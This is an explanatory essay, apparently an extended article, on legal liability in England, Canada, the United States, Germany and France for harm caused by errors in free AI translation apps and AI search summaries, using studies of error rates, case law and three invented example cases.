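# Legal liability for harm caused by free AI translation and search summaries

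## Free AI translations and search summaries, and the harm they can do

Machine translation and AI-written search answers reach more people than almost any other use of artificial intelligence, and most of those people pay nothing. In a post for Google Translate's twentieth anniversary, Google said that more than 1 billion people ask it for translation help each month, in almost 250 languages. Google's AI Overviews, the short answers that appear above its ordinary search results, reach more than 2 billion people, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). Some of this output is wrong, and people who act on it or are described in it can suffer losses.

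The law is in many respects unsettled on whether people harmed by these tools can recover compensation. Legislators and judges made most of the relevant rules for careless advisers, makers of faulty machines, newspapers that print lies, and websites that store other people's posts. A free AI tool partly resembles each of these. The natural defendant is the provider, the company that offers the tool to the public under its own name. The outputs at issue are translations and AI summaries. An AI summary is an answer that a language model writes and a search engine shows with or above its results. AI Overviews are the best-known kind.

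### How a translation can add something to the original

A large language model is a program that uses the text so far to compute how probable each possible next word or part of a word is. It adds one, then repeats the computation with the longer text. To translate, it starts with the original passage and an instruction, and builds the translation piece by piece. The result is usually good because the original makes some continuations far more probable than others. But the model chooses each piece based only on these probabilities, and unless the provider adds a separate check, no step compares the finished sentence with the original.

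Earlier neural systems often failed obviously, for instance by repeating one word dozens of times, but newer errors are harder to spot. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) classified the extra text that language models produced in commercial translation work at their company, Language Weaver. Some of it was harmless, such as a polite preface. The most difficult category was fluent, largely correct translations that added just a word or two. In their example, an English sentence mentioned "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, and the Dutch translation specified North Korea, which may well be a good guess.

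Such additions are hard to catch automatically. One method Vasileva and Sim tried looks for runs of two or three translated words with no counterpart in the original. It misses single added words, and on a medicine label one word can be the dose. A stricter setting risks too many false alarms, because good translations also contain words with no exact match in the original.

Much cruder failures still occur. In spring 2025, according to the OECD's *Google Translate Malfunctions Yield Inflammatory Translations*, users who entered ordinary phrases got back sentences about Chinese people facing death. The OECD entry is an AI-written digest of Taiwanese press reports, so it is weak evidence on the details, and it records no injury. An error like this also does less damage because the reader can see that something is wrong.

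### How an AI summary comes together

In its guide for website owners, Google describes two techniques behind AI summaries. With "query fan-out", the model turns the user's question into several related searches. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might also produce searches for herbicides and for ways to prevent weeds. With retrieval-augmented generation, the ordinary ranking system fetches pages from Google's index, and the model writes an answer from them with links to supporting pages.

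Each stage can introduce a falsehood. The fetched page may be wrong. NPR and the rating company NewsGuard tested search tools and chatbots with false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread, and the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots (Huo, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, 2026). The model may also combine accurate pages wrongly, for example by attaching one company's lawsuit to another company's name, or fill a gap with something that no page contains. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this gap-filling to incentives in how developers train and grade models. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that answers that way when uncertain.

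According to Google's *AI features and your website*, the models keep identifying more supporting pages while they generate the response. A link beside a sentence therefore shows that the system associated the page with the sentence, but it does not prove that the sentence came from the page, or even that the page agrees with it.

### How often AI summaries are wrong

Xu and colleagues collected the largest recent sample. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 queries that were trending on Google in the United States, and 7,583 of them produced an AI Overview. Queries phrased as questions produced one 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other queries. The researchers split the summaries into 98,020 individual claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. Two people rechecked 100 of these comparisons and reversed the result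 in two.

By this measure 11.0% of the claims lacked proper support. For 7.0% of claims, no cited page mentioned the point; for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it; and for the rest of the 11.0%, the cited pages disagreed with one another. The true rate may be lower, because the software did not read pages on Facebook, YouTube and similar sites. On the most generous assumption about those pages, the rate falls to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between the summary and the check. Even so, 58% of the summaries contained at least one claim that failed the check. About half of all the queries concerned sport, where a mistake rarely does harm.

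The results for health questions are worse. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026, and 96.4% produced an AI Overview. The questions came from HealthBench, a collection that OpenAI published with marking criteria written by doctors. After correcting for errors in their checking software, the researchers estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with a margin of 45% to 69%. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

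Another of their figures is more relevant to a compensation claim. In 2,065 cases, the doctors had written down in advance specific inaccurate or potentially harmful statements that a good answer must avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews contained at least one. This is not the rate of dangerous advice in health searches generally, because the questions were long (a median of 31 words) and the doctors had picked out errors they thought likely. A language model also did the marking, although it agreed with doctors slightly better than doctors agreed with each other. On questions that called for an emergency referral, 94.9% of the overviews gave one with suitable urgency.

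The 56.7% is well below the roughly 95% that Xu and colleagues found for claims about health, probably because the two studies measured different things. The higher figure is based on only 74 summaries of trending health queries, and the two teams used different software with different standards for what counts as support.

An overview can also be wrong even when its cited pages support it. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well the cited pages supported an overview and how well it scored on the doctors' criteria. The AI company Oumi tested accuracy directly for the New York Times, using 4,326 searches. It compared AI Overviews with known correct answers and found them accurate about nine times in ten. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*,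 but the share of correct answers that a reader could not verify through the links also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google replied that the benchmark was flawed and did not reflect what people actually search for, Search Engine Land reported. That is a fair objection to the exact percentage, but it does less to explain individual failures, such as an overview that linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website while stating that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction.

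Readers have little chance of telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Common Sense Media, an American child-safety organisation, found that Google's AI search features gave both with similar confidence, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026).

### Three examples

Three invented cases show how differently such errors can injure people.

In the dosage example, a patient cannot read the label on her medicine, so she photographs it with a free translation app. The app translates "one tablet every second day" as "one tablet twice a day". She follows the translation for a week and ends up in hospital with kidney damage.

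In the deadline example, a man wants to contest a tax assessment and asks a search engine for the time limit. The AI summary gives 60 days, but the official page it cites gives 30. He does not open the page, files on day 45, and loses a refund of 20,000 euros. Not clicking through is common. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on the ordinary results by 38%.

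In the false-accusation example, people who search for a roofing firm's name read in an AI summary that a consumer authority sued it for fraud. Nobody has ever sued the firm, and the summary is based on a newspaper article about a different firm in the same town. Customers cancel their orders, and the owner learns why only when one of them sends him a screenshot.

The patient and the taxpayer read the output, believed it and acted on it, so a court will ask whether it was reasonable of them to do so. The roofing firm didn't use the tool. It was harmed by how other readers reacted to the output, and it never had a chance to accept terms of use or heed a warning about mistakes. The patient suffered bodily injury, the kind of harm that courts everywhere protect against most readily, while the taxpayer lost only money. The firm lost its good name and, as a result, income. Harm to reputation falls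 under a separate body of law, defamation.

### The legal ideas a claim depends on

A claim for compensation usually rests on contract or tort. Contract law enforces what the parties promised each other. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation even if the parties have no contract. The roofing firm has no contract with the search company, but it is less clear whether the two users have one. In England and the United States, a promise generally binds only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration, and a user who pays nothing may seem to give nothing. German law does not require consideration, but a German court would still ask whether the parties meant to bind themselves.

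Negligence is the tort that covers most carelessness. The claimant must first show that the defendant owed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular person or class of people. The claimant must then prove breach, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have. The claimant must also prove causation, meaning that the breach led to the harm, so the taxpayer would fail if he would have missed the 30-day deadline anyway. Finally, the harm must be of a kind that the law compensates. Courts are wary of pure economic loss, which is lost money that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. The patient therefore starts from a stronger position than the taxpayer, even if the two providers were equally careless.

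Strict liability does not depend on proof of carelessness. Its main use here is in the law of defective products. Under a strict rule, the patient would have to show that the app was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the provider's engineers were careless. That is a considerable advantage for an outsider, who cannot see how the company built and tested its model.

An immunity defeats a claim that might otherwise succeed. In the United States, Section 230, enacted in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. The EU's hosting immunity protects a service that stores other people's content until it knows the content is illegal and fails to act. Both rules assume that someone else wrote the content, so it matters legally whether a false sentence came from a retrieved page or first appeared in the summary.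 A German court has already held Google liable for false AI Overviews, as Bonk reported in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (2026).

These ideas take different forms in common-law and civil-law systems. In the common-law systems of England, Australia, the United States and most of Canada, judges developed most tort law case by case. In the civil-law systems of Germany, most other EU countries and China, a code sets out the general rules and courts interpret it. A German lawyer with the taxpayer's file would begin with section 823 of the Civil Code, whose list of protected interests includes life, health and property but not money as such. An English lawyer would begin with earlier judgments about careless advice. American tort law is also mostly state law, so the same error can lead to different results in Texas and California.

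### How free tools earn money

These tools are free to use, but they are not gifts in the ordinary sense. Search engines make their money from advertising, and AI summaries appear on the same pages as the ads. Xu and colleagues found sponsored results on only 164 of the 7,583 pages with an AI Overview, about 2%. The share is probably higher for searches by people who want to buy something, because topics in the study such as trending news and sport attract few advertisers. When a summary leaves readers with no reason to visit another site, they still see any ads on Google's page.

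Users also supply data. Google uses people's searches and feedback to develop its generative AI, according to its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. Users cannot turn AI Overviews off, according to the same page, although after each search they can switch to a view with only web links. Because searchers get the summary by default, rather than choosing it as they would a translation app, it is harder to argue that people who accept a free service must take it as they find it.

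Companies make money less directly from free translation tools. Google sells machine translation to businesses through its cloud division, and the German company DeepL offers a free version alongside its paid subscriptions, so the free tool helps sell the paid one.

A free service can still be commercial, and this affects the provider's legal liability. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products applies to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the user pays. Under its preamble, software supplied in exchange for personal data usually counts as commercial. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 gives a defence to some suppliers who act outside any business and without a view to profit. A volunteer who publishes a translation program as a hobby might rely on that defence, but a company that runs its translator or search engine as part of its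 business could not.

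## Whether the provider owes a duty of care when there is no contract

Unless the terms of use amount to a contract, a user in a common-law country must show that the provider owed a duty of care. Running a free tool as a business does not make a company owe that duty to everyone who uses it. Whether a duty exists is a question of law, so a judge can decide it before trial, without hearing how the company built or tested its model. Goudkamp and Nolan (2023) observe in *Robinson v. Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* that deciding this question often disposes of a claim early.

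### Why lost money is harder to recover than an injury

The patient in the dosage example starts with a presumption that the provider owed her a duty of care. Goudkamp and Nolan write that a defendant whose positive act causes foreseeable physical harm will struggle to argue that it owed no duty. They find much the same in the United States, where the Restatement (Third) of Torts recognises an ordinary duty of reasonable care whenever someone's conduct creates a risk of physical harm. The Restatements are summaries of case law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and professors. The taxpayer in the deadline example faces the opposite presumption and has to find an exception, because English courts do not generally recognise a duty to protect others from pure economic loss.

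The classic explanation comes from *Ultramares v. Touche*, a New York case of 1931. An accounting firm had certified the books of a company that was in fact insolvent, and a lender that relied on the certificate lost its money. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the negligence claim because he feared exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Information spreads easily, and strangers may read a careless sentence years later and risk any amount of money on it, so its author can hardly estimate the risk or insure against it. Bodily injury is more limited, since a wrong dose harms only the people who take the medicine, whereas a wrong deadline can cost one reader 200 euros and another 2 million.

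Judges object to indeterminate liability, which is liability that nobody can set limits on in advance, rather than to liability that is merely large. A car maker whose brakes fail may injure thousands of people, and courts do not excuse it because it sold so many cars. The fact that AI Overviews has 2 billion readers therefore does not by itself rule out a duty.

Money that one person loses also often goes to someone else. The tax office still has the taxpayer's 20,000 euros, but nobody gains the kidney function that the patient has lost. The taxpayer is still worse off, but this difference helps explain why judges who feel they must limit liability somewhere choose to limit it for financial loss.

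### England

The main English exception dates from *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, a 1963 decision of the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, stood to lose its own money if its client Easipower failed. It asked its bank for a credit reference on Easipower, and the bank telephoned Easipower's bankers, Heller, according to *Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller*. Heller replied favourably, free of charge and "without responsibility". Easipower then collapsed, and the agency lost about £17,000.

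The judges accepted that careless words could give rise to a duty even without a contract. The extracts in *Banker's Liability for Negligent Reference* contain two versions of the principle. In the first, a person owes a duty if others can reasonably trust his skill or careful inquiry and he gives information to someone he knows, or should know, will rely on it. In the second, Lord Devlin looked for a relationship "equivalent to contract", in which the speaker assumes responsibility and there would be a contract but for the lack of payment.

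Heller had argued that it owed no duty of care for a free service. Lord Devlin disagreed, reasoning that nobody can enforce an unpaid promise to perform a service, but someone who performs it carelessly can be liable in tort. Skrine's *Mind Your Words* reproduces the passage in which he called payment "very good evidence" of reliance, though he did not make it a condition. He also thought it relevant whether an unpaid adviser acts purely out of good nature or gets an indirect reward. Banks, for example, give references partly to keep their customers. A company that shows advertisements beside its AI summaries, or offers a free translator to attract buyers for a paid one, resembles the bank more than someone who advises out of good nature. In *Esso v Mardon* (1976), which the Estates Gazette reported, Lord Denning likewise held a professional to the same duty whether or not the client pays.

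Hedley Byrne still lost, because Heller could not assume responsibility in a letter that disclaimed it. The headnote quoted in Designing Buildings' *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd* limits the duty to people who answer without clearly disclaiming responsibility. A provider could therefore argue that the warning beside an AI summary means it owes no duty of care for economic loss. But a warning that AI can make mistakes describes the tool's reliability and does not plainly refuse responsibility. Legislation since 1963 has also limited the effect of such notices.

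A search company might also argue that giving tax advice is not its business. That argument succeeded in *Mutual Life and Citizens' Assurance Company Ltd v Evatt*, a 1970 Privy Council appeal from Australia. An insurer had answered a policyholder's question about an investment, and the majority held that it owed him only an honest answer, because it neither advised on investments as a business nor claimed the skill to do so. Lords Reid and Morris, who had sat in *Hedley Byrne*, dissented, and several English judges have since preferred their view. A translation provider would find the argument harder to use, since translation is the service it offers.

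The taxpayer's larger obstacle is the House of Lords' *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, relying on accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million when the company had lost more than £400,000. Caparo sued the auditors and lost because, according to e-lawresources' *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman [1990] 2 AC 605 House of Lords*, they did not know about Caparo or its purpose in using the accounts. Lord Bridge distinguished advice to a known person about a known transaction from a statement in general circulation that strangers may rely on for many purposes. In *Berg Sons v Adams* (1993), Mr Justice Hobhouse set out two criteria: the statement must have been meant to serve an identifiable transaction, and its maker must have been able to foresee that someone would rely on it for that transaction, perhaps without checking.

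This scheme is hard to apply to an AI summary. Google offers the feature to everyone, but the system writes each summary in response to a query, which can reveal a good deal about its purpose. The query "How long do I have to contest a tax assessment?" gives more detail about the transaction than Fidelity's auditors had about Caparo's. A claimant also does not always need to show that the defendant knew his identity. In a case that the Estates Gazette reported, a valuer owed a duty to a lender he may not have been able to identify, because he must have known that one or more members of a limited class would probably rely on his figures. But no one at Google read the taxpayer's question. To find a duty, a court would have to treat what the software processed as something the company knew, or else accept that designing a system to answer such questions is enough. The class of people who can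 type a question into Google also has no obvious limit.

None of this need affect the patient's claim, because precedent already covers careless acts that foreseeably injure people. *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018) arose after police officers trying to arrest a suspected drug dealer on a Huddersfield street in 2008 knocked over a frail 76-year-old woman. The Court of Appeal held that the police owed her no duty of care, partly because it thought the public interest favoured leaving them free to do their work. In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Reed rejected that approach. Many judges had read *Caparo* as setting a three-part test for every claim: foreseeable harm, a sufficiently close relationship, and a duty that would be fair, just and reasonable. Lord Reed held that no such general test exists, and that courts should follow precedent where it settles the matter and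 reason from the closest analogies where it does not.

He also quoted a remark from *Perrett v Collins* (1998) that an injured claimant does not have to meet requirements from a case about negligent advice and a lost ship. *Perrett* is a useful precedent for the patient because it also involved written information. An inspector had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly, and a passenger was hurt when it crashed.

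The provider might reply that it only failed to catch an error, since English law generally imposes no duty to protect people from harm that one did not cause. Goudkamp and Nolan suggest distinguishing causing harm from failing to prevent it by asking whether the claimant would have been better off if the defendant had been absent. Without the app, the patient would have had no reason to take a tablet twice a day, and she might well have asked a pharmacist. The app supplied the instruction that injured her, so the provider's conduct looks like a positive act.

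The most detailed English guidance on AI gives her further support. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published its views on how existing law applies (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). Its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), is not binding. In its example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans, the developer may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to spot (A&O Shearman, *AI liability*). Whittaker, a member of the expert group that the drafters consulted, puts it more strongly in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, describing the developer of a narrowly targeted application as likely to be liable for harm.

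A translation app for the general public has more varied uses than a tool for radiologists, but its users are even less able to notice errors. The patient uses the app because she cannot read the label. The UKJT is more protective of companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build applications. It thinks they are unlikely to owe a duty for uses they could not foresee. But a company that offers its own translation app would struggle to argue that it could not foresee people translating labels.

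The UKJT statement is much less helpful to the taxpayer. According to A&O Shearman, it considers the developer of a model or application unlikely to be "making a statement" to the chatbot's users. Responsibility is more likely to fall on a business that presents a chatbot as speaking for it. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, someone who simply passes on information as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. But Google both develops the system and displays the answer on its own website, so neither role fits it exactly. An English court could decide either way on whether Google made the statement. Even if the court found that Google had, the taxpayer would still have to overcome *Caparo*.

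### Canada

Canadian judges put even more weight on what the defendant undertook to do. In *Deloitte & Touche v. Livent* (2017), the receiver of Livent, a theatre company whose managers had falsified its accounts, sued its auditors, Deloitte, for failing to discover the fraud. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected liability for Deloitte's work on a public offering of securities but, by four to three, upheld liability for a careless audit, as Blakes, a Canadian law firm, reported. The results differed because the two tasks had different purposes. An audit helps a company's owners supervise its managers, so losses from undetected fraud fell within its purpose, as Torys' *SCC* (2017) sets out. Deloitte had done the securities work to help Livent attract investors, and Livent's later losses had nothing to do with that.

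The majority also expected indeterminate liability to be less of a concern once judges had properly defined the relationship. As McCarthy Tétrault's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Livent* explains, this is because harm counts as reasonably foreseeable only if it falls within what the defendant undertook to do, which already excludes most strangers and most unexpected uses. A Canadian court would therefore ask whether the search company, in displaying an answer, had undertaken to provide a starting point for reading or an answer on which a person could act. The company's marketing and the layout of the page would be important evidence.

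The one decision that deals directly with a chatbot's careless statement, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is also Canadian. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking flights to Toronto and back. It said he could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

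In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers found in a single sentence that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their "commercial relationship as a service provider and consumer". He cited no case on whether a duty existed, and the tribunal handles small claims without the full procedure of a court. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis of the problem. It is also unclear whether the chatbot used a language model, because Air Canada gave no evidence about how it worked.

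The facts made the case easy. Moffatt was a customer buying tickets, the chatbot described the airline's own policy, and both sides knew what the information was for. The airline could have checked the answer against a page it had written. Google, by contrast, does not administer the tax system, and the taxpayer was not buying anything from it. Rivers also saw no reason for customers to double-check one part of a company's website against another. That reasoning is weaker when the link beside an AI summary leads to the tax authority's own page, which most people would recognise as the better source.

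### The United States

American courts often start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an earlier edition of the American Law Institute's summary of tort law. It becomes law in a state only to the extent that the state's courts adopt it. Three of its sections address most of the questions about whether a provider owes a duty of care without a contract.

Under Section 311, someone who negligently gives false information is liable if another person reasonably acts on it and is physically injured as a result. The negligence may lie in failing to check the facts or in how the person communicates them. The rule applies even if the person was not paid for the information. According to the official comment, it extends to people who give information in the course of an activity that furthers their own interests, which describes a company that earns money from advertising.

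Under section 323, someone who undertakes to perform a service, "gratuitously or for consideration", must take reasonable care if he should recognise that the service is necessary for the other person's safety. He is liable for physical harm if his carelessness increased the risk, or if the other person was harmed by relying on him. The patient would find this section harder to use, because the same app translates menus and personal letters, where safety is not usually a concern. Her best argument is that she photographed a medicine label, so the provider should have recognised that her safety depended on the translation.

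Section 552 deals with financial loss and is much narrower. It applies only if the defendant supplies the information in the course of a business, profession or employment, or in another transaction in which he has a "pecuniary interest" (a financial stake). The information must be for the guidance of others in their business transactions, and the claimant's reliance must be justifiable. The defendant is liable only to a limited group of people whom he means to guide, or to whom he knows the recipient will pass the information, and only for loss in the kind of transaction he has in mind.

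The pecuniary-interest condition protects a lawyer who gives a friend an offhand opinion in the street. It would probably not protect a search company, because an indirect interest is enough under the official comments. The taxpayer is more likely to fail on the other conditions, because his own tax dispute may not count as a business transaction and he belongs to the general public rather than to a limited group.

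Courts were rejecting similar claims a century ago. In *Jaillet v. Cashman*, a New York case from the early 1920s, the Dow Jones news ticker had misreported a Supreme Court ruling on the taxation of stock dividends. An investor who lost money by relying on the report could not recover, because the court treated the ticker service like a newspaper. In *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987), a New York judge also ruled against a subscriber who had paid to search the company's computer database. If a paying customer could not recover for misleading financial news, the taxpayer's chances with a free AI summary look poor.

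The stronger rules favour the patient, but she must address *Rosenberg v. Harwood*, which a Utah trial court decided on 27 May 2011. Lauren Rosenberg had asked Google Maps for walking directions, which took her along a rural highway with heavy traffic and no pavement for pedestrians, where a car hit her. She sued the driver, as well as Google for giving careless directions and failing to warn her. The judge dismissed the claim against Google before trial.

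The Volokh Conspiracy's *Utah Trial Court Rejects "Negligent Directions" Claim Against Google* reproduces much of the court's reasoning. The judge found no contract or other special relationship between Rosenberg and Google. Injury was foreseeable, which favoured a duty, but it was also unlikely, since pedestrians who cross a road carefully seldom get hit. Google did not have to expect a user to cross without looking. The judge gave policy the most weight, because Google might face claims from an unlimited number of readers, and checking every part of every route would heavily burden a service of high social value.

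Rosenberg argued that Google was not a publisher, because it had given the directions to her alone. The judge replied that anyone who entered the same two places would get the same route. He therefore gave Google the same protection that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia had received in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), after readers ate poisonous mushrooms. Rosenberg also argued that Google was an author, because it had created the directions, but the judge noted that courts had protected authors on similar grounds.

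Other courts do not have to follow this ruling, and the dosage example differs from it in important ways. Rosenberg's injury involved a negligent driver and perhaps her own carelessness in crossing, while the patient only followed the translation. The judge's point about identical directions also applies less well to a language model, because two people with the same label may get different translations, and the text the patient entered came from her own medicine box. However, the policy arguments about free information and unlimited claims apply to translation as much as to maps.

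An older case, *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), also gives the patient some support. A woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A California appeal court allowed her to sue the publisher for negligent misrepresentation, although she had bought the shoes from a shop and had no contract with the magazine. The publisher had endorsed the product for its own commercial benefit and had presented itself as having examined it. A translation provider that advertised its app for use in pharmacies would be closer to *Hanberry* than to *Rosenberg*. Without such advertising, an American court might still follow the Utah judge, even though the wording of section 311 covers what happened to the patient. Section 230, where it applies, would be another obstacle for the patient.

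### Germany and France

In Germany, the list of interests protected by section 823(1) of the Civil Code includes the patient's health but not the taxpayer's money. Courts have added that anyone who creates or maintains a source of danger must take reasonable precautions to protect others. A company that offers a translation app to the public, knowing that people will use it for medical instructions, would probably have this duty.

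The taxpayer could recover under section 823(2) if the provider had broken a statute meant to protect people against this kind of loss, or under section 826 if it had caused the loss intentionally and in a manner contrary to public policy. Neither provision covers a deadline generated through carelessness.

Under section 675(2), a person who gives advice or a recommendation does not have to compensate someone who suffers a loss by following it, unless liability arises from a contract, a tort or another statutory provision. The patient can therefore still bring a tort claim, and the taxpayer can still argue that he had a contract. German courts sometimes find an implied contract for information even though nobody mentioned a contract.

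The signs of such a contract are that the information is clearly very important to the recipient, who will base a significant decision on it, and that the person giving it has special expertise or an economic interest of his own. Banks are typical defendants. The taxpayer's query shows why the answer matters to him, and advertising gives the provider an economic interest. But a court must still conclude from all the circumstances that both sides meant to take on legal obligations. That is plausible when a bank employee answers an individual inquiry, but much less so when software automatically answers an anonymous searcher and displays a warning, so the taxpayer would probably lose. His position would be different if he paid. In 1978 the Federal Court of Justice accepted that the publisher of a stock-market newsletter could be liable to a subscriber, but in that case the subscription was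 a contract.

French law treats the two examples alike at this stage. Under article 1240 of the Civil Code, anyone whose fault causes damage to another must repair it, and article 1241 extends this to negligence and imprudence. Neither article lists protected interests or requires a separate duty of care. The patient and the taxpayer would both have to prove fault, damage and a causal link. The general clause can apply broadly to information. In 1951 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held that a writer could be at fault for leaving the physicist Édouard Branly out of a history of radio.

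The taxpayer would not necessarily recover everything. French judges limit claims in other ways, such as by requiring the loss to be certain and direct, and they could reduce his award if he was careless in not opening the official page. French law also bars tort claims for breach of a contractual obligation, so if the terms of use did form a contract, he would have to sue under that contract instead.

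### Whether providers should owe a duty to the whole public

Writers disagree most about England, where no court has settled the question. The barrister Jasper Wong argues that the rules for human advisers should also apply to machines. If a company markets a chatbot as an "intelligent assistant", he suggests, its duty could cover the information and advice that people would expect from a human secretary. He would not let a general disclaimer reduce the duty to nothing, but he also would not hold the company to everything its chatbot says, because users can manipulate chatbots into saying surprising things. He expects judges to consider all the relevant representations and their purpose.

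Wong relies on two 2021 Supreme Court decisions, *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* and *Khan v Meadows*, which set out six questions for negligence claims, including which risks the defendant had a duty to guard against. But those cases involved an auditor sued by its client and a doctor sued by her patient, so nobody doubted that some duty existed. The decisions are better authority on how far a duty extends than on whether a company owes one to a stranger. His argument also works better for a chatbot marketed as an assistant than for an unrequested summary above search results.

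The main objection to a duty of care is still the unlimited number of possible claimants. A&O Shearman thinks that English judges' reluctance to recognise duties to an indeterminate class will make claims against developers of general-purpose models very rare, at least where the alleged wrong is creating a source of danger. In *Injured Pedestrian Can't Sue Google for Providing Faulty Map Information*, Balasubramani (2011) thought that if Rosenberg had won the Utah case, many similar claims might have forced Google to add warnings or offer a less useful service. People who cannot afford an interpreter would lose most if free translation disappeared. Balasubramani also thought that a company selling satellite navigation might fare worse than Google did, because its customers pay and it arguably communicates with them one to one.

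A flood of claims over small losses seems unlikely. Wong points out that an individual misled by ChatGPT is unlikely to find it worthwhile to sue OpenAI unless somebody organises the litigation. A claimant who establishes a duty must also prove carelessness and causation. The fear of unlimited claims is more convincing for financial losses, where one mistaken summary of a tax rule could cost thousands of readers different sums.

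Judges also disagree about how far they should consider such consequences. The Utah judge weighed the social value of Google's service against the burden of a duty, although the claimant had suffered serious physical injuries. The English Court of Appeal reasoned similarly about policing, but the Supreme Court overruled it in *Robinson*. Lord Reed left room for policy only where established principles give no clear answer. Lords Mance and Hughes thought this unrealistic, because judges make policy choices whenever they recognise a duty. Goudkamp and Nolan largely side with Lord Reed. They cite James Plunkett's research on duty cases in Britain's highest court, which found that policy decided the outcome in only a small minority of the cases where judges invoked it. An English provider sued by the patient could therefore not count on the policy arguments that succeeded for Google in Utah.

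The UKJT statement suggests that a developer who issues updates to deal with known risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. If so, a provider that corrected dangerous translations would strengthen the case against itself. A&O Shearman finds this surprising but doubts that it would discourage updates, because a company that left a known danger in place would risk both more injuries and a finding that it had been careless.

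Under the cases, judges could recognise a duty to the whole public for foreseeable physical injury, and a duty for financial loss only where the provider invites people to rely on a tool for a particular purpose. This would protect injured users without making providers liable for everyone's financial decisions. The taxpayer would still lose against the provider of a general search engine, but he would have a much better claim against a company that offered a free assistant specifically for tax deadlines.

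## How careful the provider must be, and the comparison with professionals

A provider that owes its users a duty of care must take reasonable care, but it does not have to guarantee correct output. One wrong translation does not prove carelessness, because no known method removes every error from a language model's output. An injured user must identify something a reasonable provider would have done that this provider did not.

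### Weighing a risk against the cost of preventing it

American lawyers often state the test as a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was away. Hand wrote P for the probability of such an accident, L for the loss it would cause and B for the burden of adequate precautions. Omitting the precautions is negligent if B is smaller than P times L. Few precautions prevent every accident, so the practical comparison is between a precaution's burden and the expected loss it avoids.

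Suppose people use a translation app on 10 million medicine labels a year (all figures here are invented), and one label in 100,000 produces an error that puts someone in hospital. If each of those 100 patients loses 20,000 euros, the total loss is 2 million euros. An automatic check on dosing phrases would catch half of these errors, saving 1 million euros. The check would cost 200,000 euros to run. It would also raise false alarms on 1% of labels, each taking up about 5 euros' worth of a user's time at a pharmacy, or 500,000 euros in all. The total burden of 700,000 euros is less than the saving, so leaving out the check would be negligent. If the check raised false alarms on 3% of labels, the burden would be 1.7 million euros, and a reasonable provider could leave it out.

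Judges seldom have such figures, and English judges weigh the same considerations without a formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman on the road outside a ground. Batsmen had hit a ball that far only about six times in 30 years, so the House of Lords found no negligence. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), an employer was negligent because it had not given goggles to a mechanic who had only one good eye. The mechanic was no more likely than his colleagues to have an accident, but an accident could blind him. Translation users are similarly vulnerable because most cannot check the translation against the original.

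Under section 276 of the German Civil Code, negligence means failing to take the care required in ordinary dealings. The standard is objective, so a company's inexperience is no excuse. In all three countries, a provider may be negligent if it accepts an error rate for medicine doses that would be tolerable for football scores.

### Precautions a court might expect

Refusing to answer is the simplest precaution, but how much it hurts users depends on the tool. If the app refused to translate medicine labels, many people would be unable to read theirs. It could instead translate the label, recognise the dosing line and tell the user to confirm that line with a pharmacist. A search engine can withhold an AI summary with much less harm to users, because the ordinary links remain on the page. Google already shows summaries for only some queries. Without a summary, the taxpayer would probably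 have opened the official page and read that he had 30 days.

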